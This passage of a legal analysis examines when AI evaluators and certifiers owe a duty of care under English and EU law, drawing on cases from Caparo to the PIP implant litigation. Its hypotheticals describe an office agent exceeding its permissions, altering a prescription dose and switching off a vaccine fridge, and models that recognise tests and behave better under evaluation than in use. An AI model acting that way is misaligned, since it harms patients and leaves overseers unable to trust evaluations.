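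The hospital knows more than the evaluator about other points, including which version it is buying, which records the agent will be able to access and what work the agent will do. Suppose the evaluator wrote that the agent stays within its permissions when a human approves each change to a file, and the hospital switched the approvals off. The hospital would then be in much the same position as Northern Rock, having overlooked something it knew better than anyone. A court should therefore consider reliance on each finding separately, and could accept the hospital's reliance on the test results while rejecting its assumption that they applied to its own set-up.

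Failing to check does not always defeat a claim. If the hospital reasonably relied on the report but carelessly skipped an easy trial on dummy records, a judge could reduce its damages, as happened to the building society that recovered only half its loss from Grant Thornton.

### Limits, redactions and tests the model recognised

Evaluators often tell readers how far to rely on their reports. METR based its October review of part of Anthropic's risk report solely on the company's internal report, so a fund could not reasonably treat the review as confirming the underlying figures. An investor who saw the redactions in METR's November assessment would be expected to ask for the missing evidence, or to discount the conclusion if Anthropic refused.

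Brundage and colleagues also warn that public information about assessments rarely shows whether negative findings were softened or withheld, and that developers can influence what evaluators examine and publish. An evaluator could cite this warning against a specialist AI fund, which ought to know how the field works, but the argument would be weak against a dental practice.

A more unusual warning concerns models that seem to recognise tests and may behave better in them than at work. Suppose the evaluator reported that the office agent had mentioned the possibility of a test in a third of its runs. If the agent then behaved perfectly in the tests and badly on the wards, the hospital could hardly complain, because the evaluator had warned it of that risk. But suppose the agent had opened forbidden files in 40 of 2,000 test runs, and the evaluator misread its own logs and reported none.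 The warning would not protect the evaluator, because it gave the hospital no reason to doubt the reported count.

### When the developer updates the agent

Suppose the evaluator tests version 3.0 of the agent in January and reports in February that it stays within its permissions. The developer releases version 3.1 in April. In May the hospital reads the report, buys the agent and receives version 3.1. In June the agent exceeds its permissions, and the hospital loses £4 million.

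If the update introduced the fault, the evaluator's statement about version 3.0 was true and the claim fails. If the fault was already there in January, the hospital can argue that a careful report would have stopped the purchase. The hospital would have to prove when the fault arose, which may mean testing a version that the developer has withdrawn.

Even if it can prove this, the hospital relied on a statement about one version when it bought another. If the evaluator named version 3.0 on the first page and the hospital's contract named version 3.1, the evaluator will cite *NRAM v Steel*, since the hospital had both numbers and could have compared them. The hospital's best reply is that everyone in the industry knows developers update their products constantly, so an evaluator that knew in February that the hospital would buy in May could not have expected it to receive version 3.0. This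 reply should succeed if the update was minor and did not fix the old fault, but it would probably fail if the evaluator had stated that its findings lapsed with any new version.

The hospital has a stronger case if it bought version 3.0 in March and the developer updated it automatically, because it relied on the report for the version it was buying. But continuing to use the agent after a major, announced update is a separate decision, and a careful hospital would ask whether the findings still held. If the developer changed the model without telling customers, the hospital had no reason to ask.

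A report is dated, but a certifier that lists an agent in a public register is telling customers that the certificate is still valid. If the certifier learns about version 3.1 and leaves the entry unchanged, it may be making a careless statement about that version.

Brundage and colleagues want "living assessments, not stale PDFs", with automatic monitoring and a new review after any major change. This would benefit deployers, but an evaluator that worked this way would find it harder to argue that a customer had relied on old information.

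### Why the disclaimer worked in Hedley Byrne

An evaluator can also issue a disclaimer, a statement that it accepts no responsibility to some or all of the readers of its report. Such a disclaimer protected the bank in *Hedley Byrne*.

Lord Reid explained that a reasonable person who knows that an inquirer trusts their judgement can decline to answer, answer while making clear that they accept no responsibility, or simply answer. Someone who simply answers accepts some responsibility for taking care. Estates Gazette reproduces the passage in its report of *Smith v Eric S Bush*. Lord Wilson's explanation in *NRAM v Steel* was slightly different. He said that the advertising agency could not reasonably have relied on a reference that came with a disclaimer of responsibility.

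The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 now requires most professionals to show that their disclaimers are fair, which the bank did not have to do in 1963.

### The 1977 Act and Mrs Smith's surveyor

Section 2(1) of the Act prevents anyone from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. For other losses, section 2(2) allows an exclusion only if it is reasonable. If the exclusion is in a notice rather than a contract, the test under section 11(3) is whether it is fair and reasonable to let the defendant rely on it, given all the circumstances when the liability arose. The defendant must prove that the exclusion is reasonable.

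These controls cover liability incurred in the course of a business, which the Act defines to include professions and public authorities. The UK AI Security Institute is therefore within them. A non-profit group that publishes free research might argue that it is not running a business, and if a court agreed, a clear disclaimer would almost certainly protect it, as in *Hedley Byrne*. (Since 2015 a separate Act has covered notices addressed to consumers, but investment funds, hospitals and dental practices are not consumers.)

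Mrs Smith had signed a form with a clear disclaimer, accepting that the surveyors took no responsibility to her, and her copy of the report repeated it in red lettering. The Harrises' form described the valuation as solely for the council's information and advised them to hire their own surveyor.

The Court of Appeal had decided against the Harrises because it reasoned that the Act controls only attempts to exclude liability for negligence. If a disclaimer prevents a duty of care from arising, there is no negligence and the Act does not apply. The House of Lords rejected this argument because it would let anyone escape the Act by choosing the right words. Section 13(1) extends the controls to notices that exclude the duty itself, so judges must ask whether there would have been a duty without the disclaimer, and then whether the disclaimer is reasonable.

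Lord Griffiths named four matters that a judge should always consider, and they do not all point the same way for AI evaluators.

The first is bargaining power. Mrs Smith could only accept the disclaimer or go without the loan. A hospital group or a venture fund can negotiate, but a dental practice has almost as little power as she had.

The second is whether the reader could reasonably have obtained the advice elsewhere, given the cost and time. A large fund might hire its own evaluator, if the developer would give that evaluator access, but a dental practice could not justify the cost.

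The third factor, the difficulty of the task, helps evaluators most. Lord Griffiths considered valuing a modest house to be at the lower end of a surveyor's expertise. Predicting whether a capable model will try to escape human control is extremely difficult, since researchers have no settled way of doing it. But evaluators also do simpler things, such as recording which version they tested and counting how often it opened a forbidden file. A disclaimer that is reasonable for the prediction may be hard to defend for these simpler tasks.

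The fourth factor is the practical effect of the decision, including the sums at stake and the insurance available. The surveyors could insure against the loss of one modest house, but that loss might have ruined Mrs Smith. A £200,000 evaluation can lead to each of several hundred customers losing many times that amount. Lord Griffiths accepted that where "breathtaking sums of money" depend on advice and adequate insurance is impossible to obtain, it may be reasonable for advisers to exclude liability or limit it to the amount their insurance covers.

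The Lords also gave weight to the use of Mrs Smith's money to pay for the valuation, and held that neither disclaimer was reasonable. But Lord Griffiths expressly left open the outcome for industrial property, large blocks of flats and very expensive houses, where buyers might be expected to get their own survey. Most sales of AI agents to large organisations are closer to those cases than to Mrs Smith's.

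### The missing disclaimer in Bannerman

Few auditors used disclaimers in their reports until a Scottish case, *Royal Bank of Scotland v Bannerman Johnstone Maclay*, showed the risk of omitting them. A company had gone into receivership in 1998 owing the bank about £13 million. The bank alleged that the company's accounts had concealed a fraud and that careful auditors would have found it. The lending agreement required the company to send the bank its audited accounts, and the auditors had learned of this requirement.

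According to ACCA's *The Use of Disclaimers in Audit Reports*, the judge, Lord Macfadyen, remarked that the auditors could have disclaimed responsibility to the bank once they knew about the requirement. The appeal court upheld his decision in 2005. *Alice in Wonderland (or how to extract millions from auditors)* (Macdonald, 2007) notes that this was only a preliminary ruling on the law. The court held that the bank could have a claim if the auditors knew it would rely on the accounts, even if they did not intend it to. It also treated the lack of a disclaimer as relevant.

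*Bannerman* does not bind English courts and fits awkwardly with *MAN v Freightliner*, in which English judges required more than foreseeable reliance. It still shows the risk to evaluators of omitting a disclaimer. A developer's contract with a bank or hospital may require the developer to supply an independent evaluation every year. If the evaluator reads this clause and delivers the report without a disclaimer, the bank or hospital can argue that the evaluator owed it a duty of care, an argument the evaluator could easily have prevented.

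The accountancy profession disagreed about how to respond. The accounting firm PwC added a disclaimer to its standard audit reports, and in January 2003 the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales recommended one to its members. ACCA, another professional body for accountants, discouraged standard disclaimers because they could make readers value the audit less. It preferred auditors to protect themselves by doing the work properly and to deal with known readers individually. If a lender writes to say that it intends to rely on the accounts, ACCA advises the auditor to reply.

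Evaluators face the same choice. Many want outsiders to trust their conclusions, but a first-page notice that nobody may rely on the report makes that harder.

### Barclays Bank v Grant Thornton

The standard disclaimer, now called a Bannerman clause, had its first full test in *Barclays Bank v Grant Thornton* (2015). Barclays and Lloyds had agreed to lend up to £250 million to the Von Essen hotel group, which had to show regularly that its finances met the terms of the loan. Fieldfisher's *Triumph Of The Disclaimer* (2015) explains that the group hired Grant Thornton to carry out audits for this purpose, which no statute required. Two of the group's employees gave the auditors false information, the group collapsed in 2011, and Barclays claimed about £45 million.

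On the first page of each two-page report, Grant Thornton disclaimed responsibility for its work and its opinion to everyone except the company and its director. It asked the court to dismiss the claim without a trial. Mr Justice Cooke assumed that Grant Thornton knew Barclays would rely on the reports, and said that a duty of care would have been "clearly arguable" without the disclaimer. He dismissed the claim because of the disclaimer.

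The manager at Barclays said he had not read the disclaimer, but the judge held that it was so prominent that the bank ought to have been aware of it. Gowling WLG's *Clause & Effect* lists his reasons for finding the disclaimer reasonable under the 1977 Act. Barclays was a sophisticated bank, familiar with such clauses. It had not hired or paid Grant Thornton for these reports and had no contact with the firm about them. In a separate engagement, it had made sure that Grant Thornton accepted responsibility to it, so it knew how to get that protection and roughly on what terms. Those terms would have included a cap on liability, so Barclays, which the judge described as "seeking a free ride", would have been better off if the disclaimer failed than if it had paid for the right to sue.

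This is probably the closest English case to a commercial reader's claim against an AI evaluator. As with most AI evaluations, no statute required the work, the client passed the report on, and the reader paid nothing. Barclays had an advantage many deployers lack, because the reports existed largely to satisfy its own loan agreement.

The decision is hard to square with Lord Oliver's reading of *Smith v Eric S Bush* in *Caparo*. He said that an expressed intention that nobody else should act on advice "cannot prevail against actual or presumed knowledge" that somebody probably will. Mr Justice Cooke thought that Barclays could not rely on the parties' shared expectations after Grant Thornton had told the bank that any reliance was at its own risk. The difference between the readers best explains the different results. CMS's *Effect of disclaimer clause in audit report* warns that consumers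 and small businesses may still be able to challenge a disclaimer like Grant Thornton's.

A deployer has one good way to distinguish *Barclays*, which is to show that it could not have paid the evaluator to accept responsibility. The bank could have paid Grant Thornton to accept it, and had done so before. If an evaluator refuses to deal with customers on any terms, or its contract with the developer forbids it to do so, nobody can accuse the deployer of avoiding the fee.

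The clause does not always end a claim at an early stage. In the later case of *Amathus Drinks v EAGK* (2023), the buyers of a company sued the accountants who had prepared the accounts for the sale and issued a certificate. Clyde & Co's *The Silver Bullet that missed* (2023) reports that the accountants relied on *Barclays* and a similar disclaimer but failed to have the claim dismissed. According to Travers Smith's *Auditors' disclaimer dodged, for now*, one distinction was that Barclays was a sophisticated financial business that knew all about these disclaimers.

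The decision settled only that the claim deserved a trial. It may still matter to evaluators because the accountants' disclaimer was in their schedule of engagement, as Mondaq's *Negligence claim against accountants can proceed to trial despite contractual disclaimer* notes, while Grant Thornton's was on the first page of its report. Evaluators that state their terms only in a confidential contract with the developer should not expect the protection Grant Thornton received.

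### How the wording would fare

METR's autumn reports contain two caveats that other evaluators could adopt. Accountants who examine AI systems can add two more, the restricted-use wording of SOC 2 reports and the Bannerman clause. The table lists the predicted effect of each if the evaluator knew who the reader was and what decision the reader was making, and so would owe a duty of care without the caveat.

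| Wording | Venture fund | Large hospital | Dental practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review is based only on the developer's own report | Defeats a claim that the developer's data were false, but not a claim that the evaluator misread them | Same | Same, if the wording is plain |
| The developer has redacted important evidence | Reliance probably unreasonable unless the fund asked for more | Reliance doubtful on the points affected | Reliance may be reasonable if the conclusion sounds firm |
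| Only specified, knowledgeable readers may use the report | Strong defence if investors are not listed | Helps the hospital if customers are listed | May exclude dentists who lack the required knowledge |
| The evaluator accepts responsibility only to its client | Very likely effective | Probably effective | Could well be unreasonable |

The hospital's position under a Bannerman clause is the least certain. The hospital has lawyers who will read the first page, and it can refuse to buy. But hospitals do not read AI evaluations as routinely as banks read accounts, and AI evaluation has no standard disclaimer that buyers would expect. A judge might also be less willing to enforce the clause if the evaluator had let the developer use the report as a sales document.

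Before signing, the hospital should ask the evaluator to accept responsibility to it in writing, for a fee and up to a stated limit. If the evaluator offers this at a sensible price and the hospital declines, *Barclays* will be very hard to distinguish. Declining an extravagant price would not count against the hospital in the same way. Lenders had begun to offer house buyers, for an extra £100 to £200, a valuation for which the valuer accepted liability but did no additional work. Lord Templeman was not persuaded that this option made the disclaimer on the ordinary valuation fair.

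## When the AI system injures people or damages property

The patient injured by the office agent cannot meet Lord Oliver's conditions in *Caparo*. She never read the evaluator's report, so she did not rely on it, and the evaluator did not know she existed. If those conditions governed her claim, she would recover nothing from the evaluator, even though it might have to compensate the hospital for a purely financial loss.

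Lord Oliver drew up his conditions in Caparo for people who lose money by acting on a statement themselves, so they do not govern cases where an AI system injures people or damages property. In the same speech, he set apart careless statements that lead to physical injury, whether the victim is the person who acted on the statement or somebody else. His examples were a chemist's assistant who mislabels a dangerous medicine, an architect who tells a bricklayer to remove the keystone of an arch, and a doctor who gives careless telephone advice to the parent of a sick child, where the child has not relied on anything the doctor said.

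Lord Oliver thought it hard to separate foreseeability from proximity in these cases, because harm is virtually inevitable if anyone follows the advice. Suppose the agent had permission to read prescriptions but not to change them. It altered a dose while tidying up duplicate records, and a nurse gave the patient ten times the right amount. The injury was foreseeable but far from inevitable, since a hospital might use the same faulty agent for years without hurting anyone, and an evaluator would stress that difference. The patient therefore cannot rely on Lord Oliver's examples alone and has to turn to cases about people who inspect or approve dangerous things for others.

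### The surveyor who let a damaged ship sail

The hardest of these cases for her concerns the *Nicholas H*, a bulk carrier taking lead and zinc concentrates from South America to Europe. In February 1986 the ship developed a crack in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. At the urging of the US Coast Guard, its owners called in their classification society, Japan's Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK). Classification societies inspect ships and decide whether they meet the society's standards. Without that approval, a ship and its cargo are too expensive to insure.

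In the House of Lords case *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), NKK's surveyor, Mr Ducat, recommended permanent repairs, which would have required unloading the cargo and putting the ship in dry dock. The owners objected to the expense. On 2 March he changed his mind and passed the ship to finish its voyage after temporary repairs. It sailed that day, the new welds cracked the day after, and the ship sank on 9 March without loss of life.

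The cargo was worth more than $6 million. International conventions cap a shipowner's liability according to the size of the ship, so the cargo owners settled with the shipowners for about $500,000. They sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million or so. As in *Caparo*, the courts decided the question of duty before any trial. They assumed that Ducat had been careless, that his carelessness had sunk the ship, and that the danger to the cargo was foreseeable. The Lords held, by four to one, that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

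Lord Steyn, whose reasons the majority adopted, said that a court must consider proximity and fairness as well as foreseeability, whatever kind of harm the claimant has suffered. He was willing to assume proximity but rejected the claim on fairness.

Lord Steyn's main reason was commercial. The cargo had travelled under the Hague Rules, an international code that divides the risks of a voyage between shipowners and cargo owners, and both sides buy insurance on that basis. He expected that if NKK had to pay for lost cargo, it would recover the money from shipowners through higher fees or indemnities, and cargo owners would then have got round the limits on what shipowners owed them. Every cargo dispute might also involve another defendant and insurer. NKK carried out about 14,500 surveys a year, and he saw no reason why a duty would apply to surveys of damaged ships but not to routine ones.

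He also gave weight to NKK's public role. It was a non-profit body that existed to promote safety at sea, and without classification societies, governments would have had to do the work. He feared that the threat of claims would make the societies defensive, and that they might refuse to survey the ships that most needed it.

A non-profit evaluator could make the argument about public role almost unchanged. The commercial argument would help it much less, because no international code divides losses between AI developers and the people their systems injure, and the patient has never agreed to limit what anyone owes her.

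Lord Steyn also treated the damage as indirect. The case for a duty might have been strong if the surveyor had dropped a lighted cigarette into a hold full of combustible cargo. But the shipowner was primarily responsible for sending out a seaworthy ship, and NKK had only a subsidiary role, as most AI evaluators do.

Lord Lloyd's dissent contains the best arguments for the patient. Ducat had no legal power to stop the ship, but Lord Lloyd found it inconceivable that it would have sailed if Ducat had stuck to his first recommendation. He imagined a fitter who secures an inspection cover with four bolts instead of the usual six, so that the sea gets in and ruins the cargo. The fitter would be liable, and Lord Lloyd could not see why a surveyor who had told him that four bolts were enough should escape liability.

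He thought it almost self-evident that Ducat owed a duty to the crew, whose lives depended on his decision. NKK's own barrister was inclined to accept this, though he did not formally concede it. The majority did not need to decide the point. *Marc Rich* therefore protects evaluators against some owners of damaged property, but it is weak authority on injury claims.

### The inspector who passed an unsafe aircraft

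*Marc Rich* could at first be read more widely. Murphy (1995), in *Negligently inflicted psychiatric harm*, understood the Lords to require every claimant, even one who has suffered physical harm, to establish foreseeability, proximity and fairness explicitly. On that reading, an inspector could ask a judge to weigh the inspector's public usefulness against each injured person's claim.

The Court of Appeal rejected that approach three years later in *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1998). The first defendant had built an aircraft from a kit. The second had inspected it and certified it as airworthy, and the third, the Popular Flying Association, had issued the certificate that allowed it to fly. The propeller did not match the gearbox, and the aircraft crashed, injuring a passenger, Mr Perrett.

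The inspector and the association relied on *Marc Rich* and the cases about economic loss. All three judges held that both defendants owed the injured passenger a duty of care, which extended to any passenger in the aircraft. Lord Justice Hobhouse said that *Marc Rich* had no relevance to personal injury and added nothing to what an injured person must prove, so long as the claim fell within established principles. He said that denying the duty "would leave a gap in the law of tort".

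*Perrett* is authority against two objections that an evaluator would probably raise against the patient. A passenger can be owed a duty without reading the certificate or knowing that it exists. A body that works for the public good can also owe a duty, as did the association, a club for amateur aircraft builders that carried out functions delegated to it by the Civil Aviation Authority.

In 2000 the Court of Appeal went further in the case of Michael Watson, a boxer who suffered brain damage in a title fight because nobody at the ringside could resuscitate him immediately. The British Boxing Board of Control had not staged the fight, but its rules determined what medical care the organisers provided. The court held that the Board owed Watson a duty of care. An evaluator that both writes the safety rules a developer must follow and tests for compliance could find this case hard to distinguish.

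### The wells that nobody tested for arsenic

In *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006), many people suffered serious physical harm, and the claim still failed. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, summarises the facts. UNICEF, the World Bank and other organisations had installed more than 4 million shallow wells across rural Bangladesh to replace pond water that was making people ill. The well water was free of harmful bacteria, but much of it contained arsenic, which put between 35 million and 77 million people at risk.

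The British Geological Survey, part of the Natural Environment Research Council, went to Bangladesh to study how efficiently different well designs worked. It tested water samples for a list of elements and published the results. It did not test for arsenic, because standard groundwater tests did not then include it. Binod Sutradhar, a carpenter with arsenic poisoning, alleged that the report had led the health authorities to believe the water was safe. *Poisoned Wells* (2005), a note on the case in the Court of Appeal, reports that 699 other villagers had suffered the same harm.

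The House of Lords called the claim hopeless and refused to let it go to trial. The Survey had no connection with the drinking-water project, and nobody had asked it to find out whether the water was fit to drink, so it had no duty to test for anything. The judges also found no statement in the report that the water was safe. The report listed the elements tested, noted that some of them affected whether water was toxic, and did not mention arsenic. One judge thought that this case, if any, was "bound to fall at the proximity hurdle".

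Sutradhar's side could fairly reply that a report that lists some toxic elements and comments on health may lead a reader to assume that it covers all the important ones. *Poisoned Wells* describes the authorities as having reasonably and foreseeably made that assumption. But the Lords judged the report by its contents, and a reader who checked the list could see that arsenic was missing.

The judges also had to deal with *Perrett*. *Duties of care* (Tettenborn, 2006), a law professor's note written on the day of the judgment, explains that they distinguished between controlling what people do and merely doing something that may lead them to act in a particular way. The aircraft inspector in *Perrett* had control, while the Survey was in the same position as a careless textbook writer.

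### Evaluators whose approval is a condition of release

Suppose a law, or the developer's contracts with its customers, forbids releasing the office agent until the evaluator approves it. The evaluator then decides whether any hospital can use the agent, much as the inspector decided whether Mr Perrett's aircraft could fly. If the evaluator carelessly approves an agent that rewrites prescriptions, an English court would probably hold that the evaluator owed the patient a duty of care. She would still have to prove that a careful evaluator would have withheld approval.

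Few evaluators of frontier models appear to have this power. The terms that METR has published for its work at Anthropic deal with access, redactions and publication, and a right to publish negative findings does not let an evaluator stop a release. A developer might promise to wait for an evaluator's report without promising to act on it, which would give the evaluator some influence over the timing but leave the decision to the developer.

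Commercial pressure can give a certifier a less formal kind of control. If insurers refused to cover any agent without a particular certificate, the certifier would have power over developers similar to NKK's power over shipowners. Lord Steyn accepted that NKK had control in practice, but the cargo owners' claim still failed. The patient could answer with Lord Lloyd's remarks about the crew. Her argument would be weaker if the developer could easily have gone to a rival certifier with lower standards.

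The evaluator's control also has to cover the version of the agent that harmed the patient and the way it was used. The evaluator does not control an update that the developer can release without new approval, or a hospital that gives the agent work the approval does not cover.

### Evaluators that only publish

An evaluator that tests the agent on its own initiative and puts the results on its website looks much more like Tettenborn's textbook author. In *Candler*, Lord Justice Asquith raised the case of a mapmaker who carelessly leaves a reef off a chart, on which the captain of the *Queen Mary* then relies. Lord Justice Denning thought the mapmaker would not be liable, because he published his work to give information and had no particular transaction in mind. That answer is startling given the danger to the passengers, and a modern court might want to reconsider it for a chart sold to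 ships' captains. But *Sutradhar* suggests that a claim against an evaluator that simply publishes research would fail.

Many evaluators fall between the mapmaker and the aircraft inspector. They have no say in whether the agent is released, but they give their findings to a particular hospital that is about to decide whether to use it. The patient's best authority is *Clay v Crump* (1964), which Lord Steyn discussed in *Marc Rich*. An architect told a demolition contractor that it was safe to leave a wall standing. The contractor left it, and it collapsed on a workman. The architect owed the workman a duty of care, although the workman had not relied on the advice himself.

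Lord Steyn distinguished that case because the architect was primarily responsible for leaving the wall in a dangerous state. An evaluator would draw the same distinction, since the developer built the agent and the hospital decides how to use it. The patient could reply that the evaluator answered the question her safety depended on, and did so for a hospital it knew about. Her claim would be fairly strong if the evaluator had told that hospital the agent could not alter prescriptions, but much weaker if it had given the hospital a general reliability score.

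In these intermediate cases the patient may have a better claim than the hospital. The hospital has to prove that it was entitled to rely on the report without checking, and a disclaimer may defeat its claim. The patient doesn't have to prove this, and the Unfair Contract Terms Act forbids professionals to exclude liability for negligently causing injury. An evaluator can still protect itself by stating accurately what it tested, since this limits what the report assures anyone of.

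### A hazard the evaluator never tested for

Suppose the evaluator had tested only whether the agent stayed within its permissions, and the report listed every test and did not mention arithmetic. The hospital then authorised the agent to calculate doses, the agent made an arithmetical error, and the patient was injured. These facts are very close to those in *Sutradhar*, and the claim should fail for the same reason.

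The result could be different if the report's summary described the agent as "safe for use on hospital wards". An ordinary reader would take that to cover the calculation of doses, whatever tests the appendix listed. In *Sutradhar*, the Lords stressed that the geologists' report did not purport to certify that the water was fit to drink. Evaluators who write a cautious technical report but allow the developer to summarise it as a finding that the system is safe give up much of the protection that the case offers.

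An evaluator also has a poor defence if it argues that its report did not cover a risk it was supposed to check. An aircraft inspector who never examined the propeller could not escape liability by arguing that the certificate did not mention propellers, because a certificate of airworthiness covers whatever makes an aircraft safe to fly. An evaluator whose approval is required before an agent can be used clinically would be in the same position if it did not test how the agent calculates doses.

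Even if the evaluator owed a duty, the patient would have to show that a competent evaluator would have tested for the hazard. One of the judges in *Sutradhar* saw this as another formidable difficulty, since the accepted view at the time was that nobody needed to test for arsenic. AI evaluation is so new that there are probably many hazards nobody is yet expected to test for. This defence will not last indefinitely for any given hazard, because once an incident has become widely known and other evaluators have added a test for it, leaving the test out begins to look careless.

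### When other people are also to blame

The hospital owes the patient a duty of care, and she would normally sue it first. In *Sutradhar* the government and the aid agencies that ran the well programme were much more closely involved than the geologists, and this counted heavily against the claimant. But a defendant may still owe a duty when others are also at fault. In *Clay v Crump* the workman succeeded against the architect, the demolition contractor and his own employer.

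If the hospital pays the patient in full, she has no reason to sue the evaluator, but the hospital may sue. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows someone liable for an injury to recover a fair share from anyone else liable for the same injury. A good disclaimer might therefore defeat the hospital's claim for its own £4 million of disruption but still leave the evaluator liable to contribute to the patient's damages.

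Evaluators of frontier models often test for larger dangers, such as whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If an evaluator carelessly reports that a model would not, and a terrorist uses the model to make one, the victims face a further obstacle, because English law seldom holds one person liable for failing to prevent another's deliberate crime. It makes some exceptions for those who control the source of the danger. In 1970 the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable for damage to a yacht by young offenders who had escaped its officers' supervision. An evaluator with the power to block a release might conceivably fall within such an exception, but one that only publishes its findings almost certainly would not.

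### Damaged property

Suppose the agent has access to the hospital's building controls and switches off a refrigerator, spoiling £600,000 worth of vaccines. Because this is physical damage, the hospital does not have to meet Lord Oliver's conditions to recover its loss, but it does have to overcome *Marc Rich*.

The comparison weakens the hospital's case because, like the cargo owners, the hospital is a commercial party that could have insured its goods and has a contract with the party mainly responsible for the loss. If that contract limits the developer's liability to £100,000, the evaluator will argue that the hospital is trying to avoid a limit it agreed to. Lord Lloyd answered that a contract between two parties has no bearing on what a careless third party owes. His argument is strong in principle, but he was alone in accepting it. The hospital's better argument would be that it had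 read the report and reasonably relied on it. The cargo owners could not argue this, because they did not know that NKK was aboard.

Whether deleted records count as property damage is even more doubtful. English judges have been reluctant to treat information as property that can be physically damaged, so a hospital that loses a database may have suffered only economic loss, in which case *Caparo* would govern its claim.

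### PIP breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

The largest European dispute about a certifier's liability to injured people began in 2010, when French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. PIP went into liquidation, and a French court later convicted its founder of fraud. Many of the women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

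TÜV Rheinland was PIP's "notified body", a private organisation that a European government has authorised to check whether products meet EU requirements. PIP could not lawfully sell its implants in the EU without the certificate. In that respect TÜV Rheinland resembled the inspector in *Perrett*. But it had mainly assessed PIP's design documents and quality control system, and had not examined the implants as they came off the production line.

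Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and had never checked PIP's business records or ordered tests on the implants. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (February 2017), the court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court also held that EU law involves notified bodies to protect the people who will use the devices. It left each country's law to decide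 when a careless notified body must compensate them.

Ms Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice four months later, because TÜV Rheinland had learned of nothing that should have made it investigate. In February 2020 the same court ruled on a health insurer's claim for the cost of removing implants from its members. It held that TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP did not protect patients, but that the legislation on notified bodies did, so a patient could sue a notified body that had broken its duties under that legislation. The court sent the case back to a lower court to re-examine the facts.

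In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable and ordered interim payments of €3,000 each to more than 1,600 women. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent from September 2006. By then, a proper check of PIP's purchases should have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the implants it made.

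The French and German judges considered the same certifier and the same European rules, but they disagreed, mainly about what a careful certifier would have noticed. A woman's chances of winning therefore depended on where she sued and, in France, on when she had received her implants.

### What the PIP cases suggest for AI certifiers

As passed in 2024, the EU's AI Act lets developers assess most high-risk AI systems themselves. They need a notified body mainly for AI in products that already required one, including many medical devices, and for some biometric systems. A notified body would probably have to assess a system that recommends drug doses, but not the office agent.

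A patient injured by such a system could argue, as Ms Schmitt did, that the certifier's work exists partly for her benefit, since the Act's stated aims include a high level of protection for health and safety. A German court could well treat the duties of AI certifiers as it treated TÜV Rheinland's in 2020. An English judge would decide the question under the common law, where *Perrett* would support the patient's claim because the developer could not sell the system without the certificate. The certifier's best reply would be that it had approved only the developer's procedures and given no assurance about the system itself.

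The reply would be less convincing than it was for TÜV Rheinland. AI certifiers under the Act assess the technical documentation as well as the quality system. They can obtain the developer's training and test data, and they must run their own tests if the developer's tests do not satisfy them. The Act also requires them to carry liability insurance.

PIP had one gel approved and used another. A developer could likewise submit one model for assessment and sell customers a different one, or retrain the approved model without telling anyone. A certifier could detect this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model it tested with that of the model in use, which is roughly as simple as comparing purchases of gel with sales of implants. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the certifier would need access to them, and a refusal would be a reason to investigate.

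After the scandal, the EU began to require unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. The AI Act calls for periodic audits but does not expressly require any of them to be unannounced. If a certifier of a biometric system missed a well-hidden fraud, it could therefore still rely on the 2017 ruling. It could hardly do so if hospitals or police forces had been sending it reports of failures that the certified model should not have produced.

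## Whether liability would be fair, just and reasonable

A German patient could base her claim on legislation meant partly to protect her, but an English investor or hospital that lost money because of a careless AI evaluation would have no such legislation and no direct precedent. After *Robinson*, a judge facing a new kind of claim can ask whether a duty of care would be fair, just and reasonable, so policy arguments could decide the case. These arguments matter less in personal injury claims, which *Perrett* already supports.

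### Losses far larger than the fee

In the running example, the evaluator earned £200,000, and its carelessness cost the investor £20 million and the hospital £4 million. If ten hospitals had each lost £4 million, their claims would total two hundred times the fee. Even if the evaluator put the chance of having to pay each hospital at only 1%, it would need to set aside £40,000 per hospital, and five hospitals would use up the whole fee.

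Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less capital than developers or insurers. They worry that auditors would sensibly turn down work on the riskiest systems, where an outside opinion is most valuable.

A large gap between fee and damages has not by itself stopped English courts from imposing liability. Mrs Smith's damages were nearly 120 times the £36.89 she paid for the inspection, a higher multiple than the investor's. But an evaluator's risk is much harder to insure than a surveyor's, because its losses can all arise together. A surveyor who misses an unsupported chimney harms one buyer, and the next house is a separate risk, whereas an evaluator that misses a fault in an agent has made the same mistake for every customer.

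### A small field with few standards

Few organisations can do this work. Fathom, which sponsored a Californian bill on certifying AI, estimated that only a handful were qualified to be certifiers (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). If liability drove out two or three, readers would have fewer reports. The remaining evaluators might hedge their findings so heavily that a hospital could learn nothing useful from them. Lord Steyn had similar fears about classification societies, as did the Supreme Court of California about auditors in *Bily v Arthur Young* (1992).

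Some hedging in evaluators' reports would be an improvement, because a cautious report is more accurate when the evidence is thin. Surveyors also kept valuing houses for lenders after *Smith v Eric S Bush* held that they owed buyers a duty of care, though surveying was an established profession that insurers understood.

The technology industry does not seem to regard liability as unfair to evaluators in principle. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which four trade associations call the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The associations want auditors to face legal consequences for negligence, and they want standards that would let shareholders, the public and the courts rely on audit reports. Because their members are the companies that auditors would examine, the associations may be thinking mainly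 of claims by developers.

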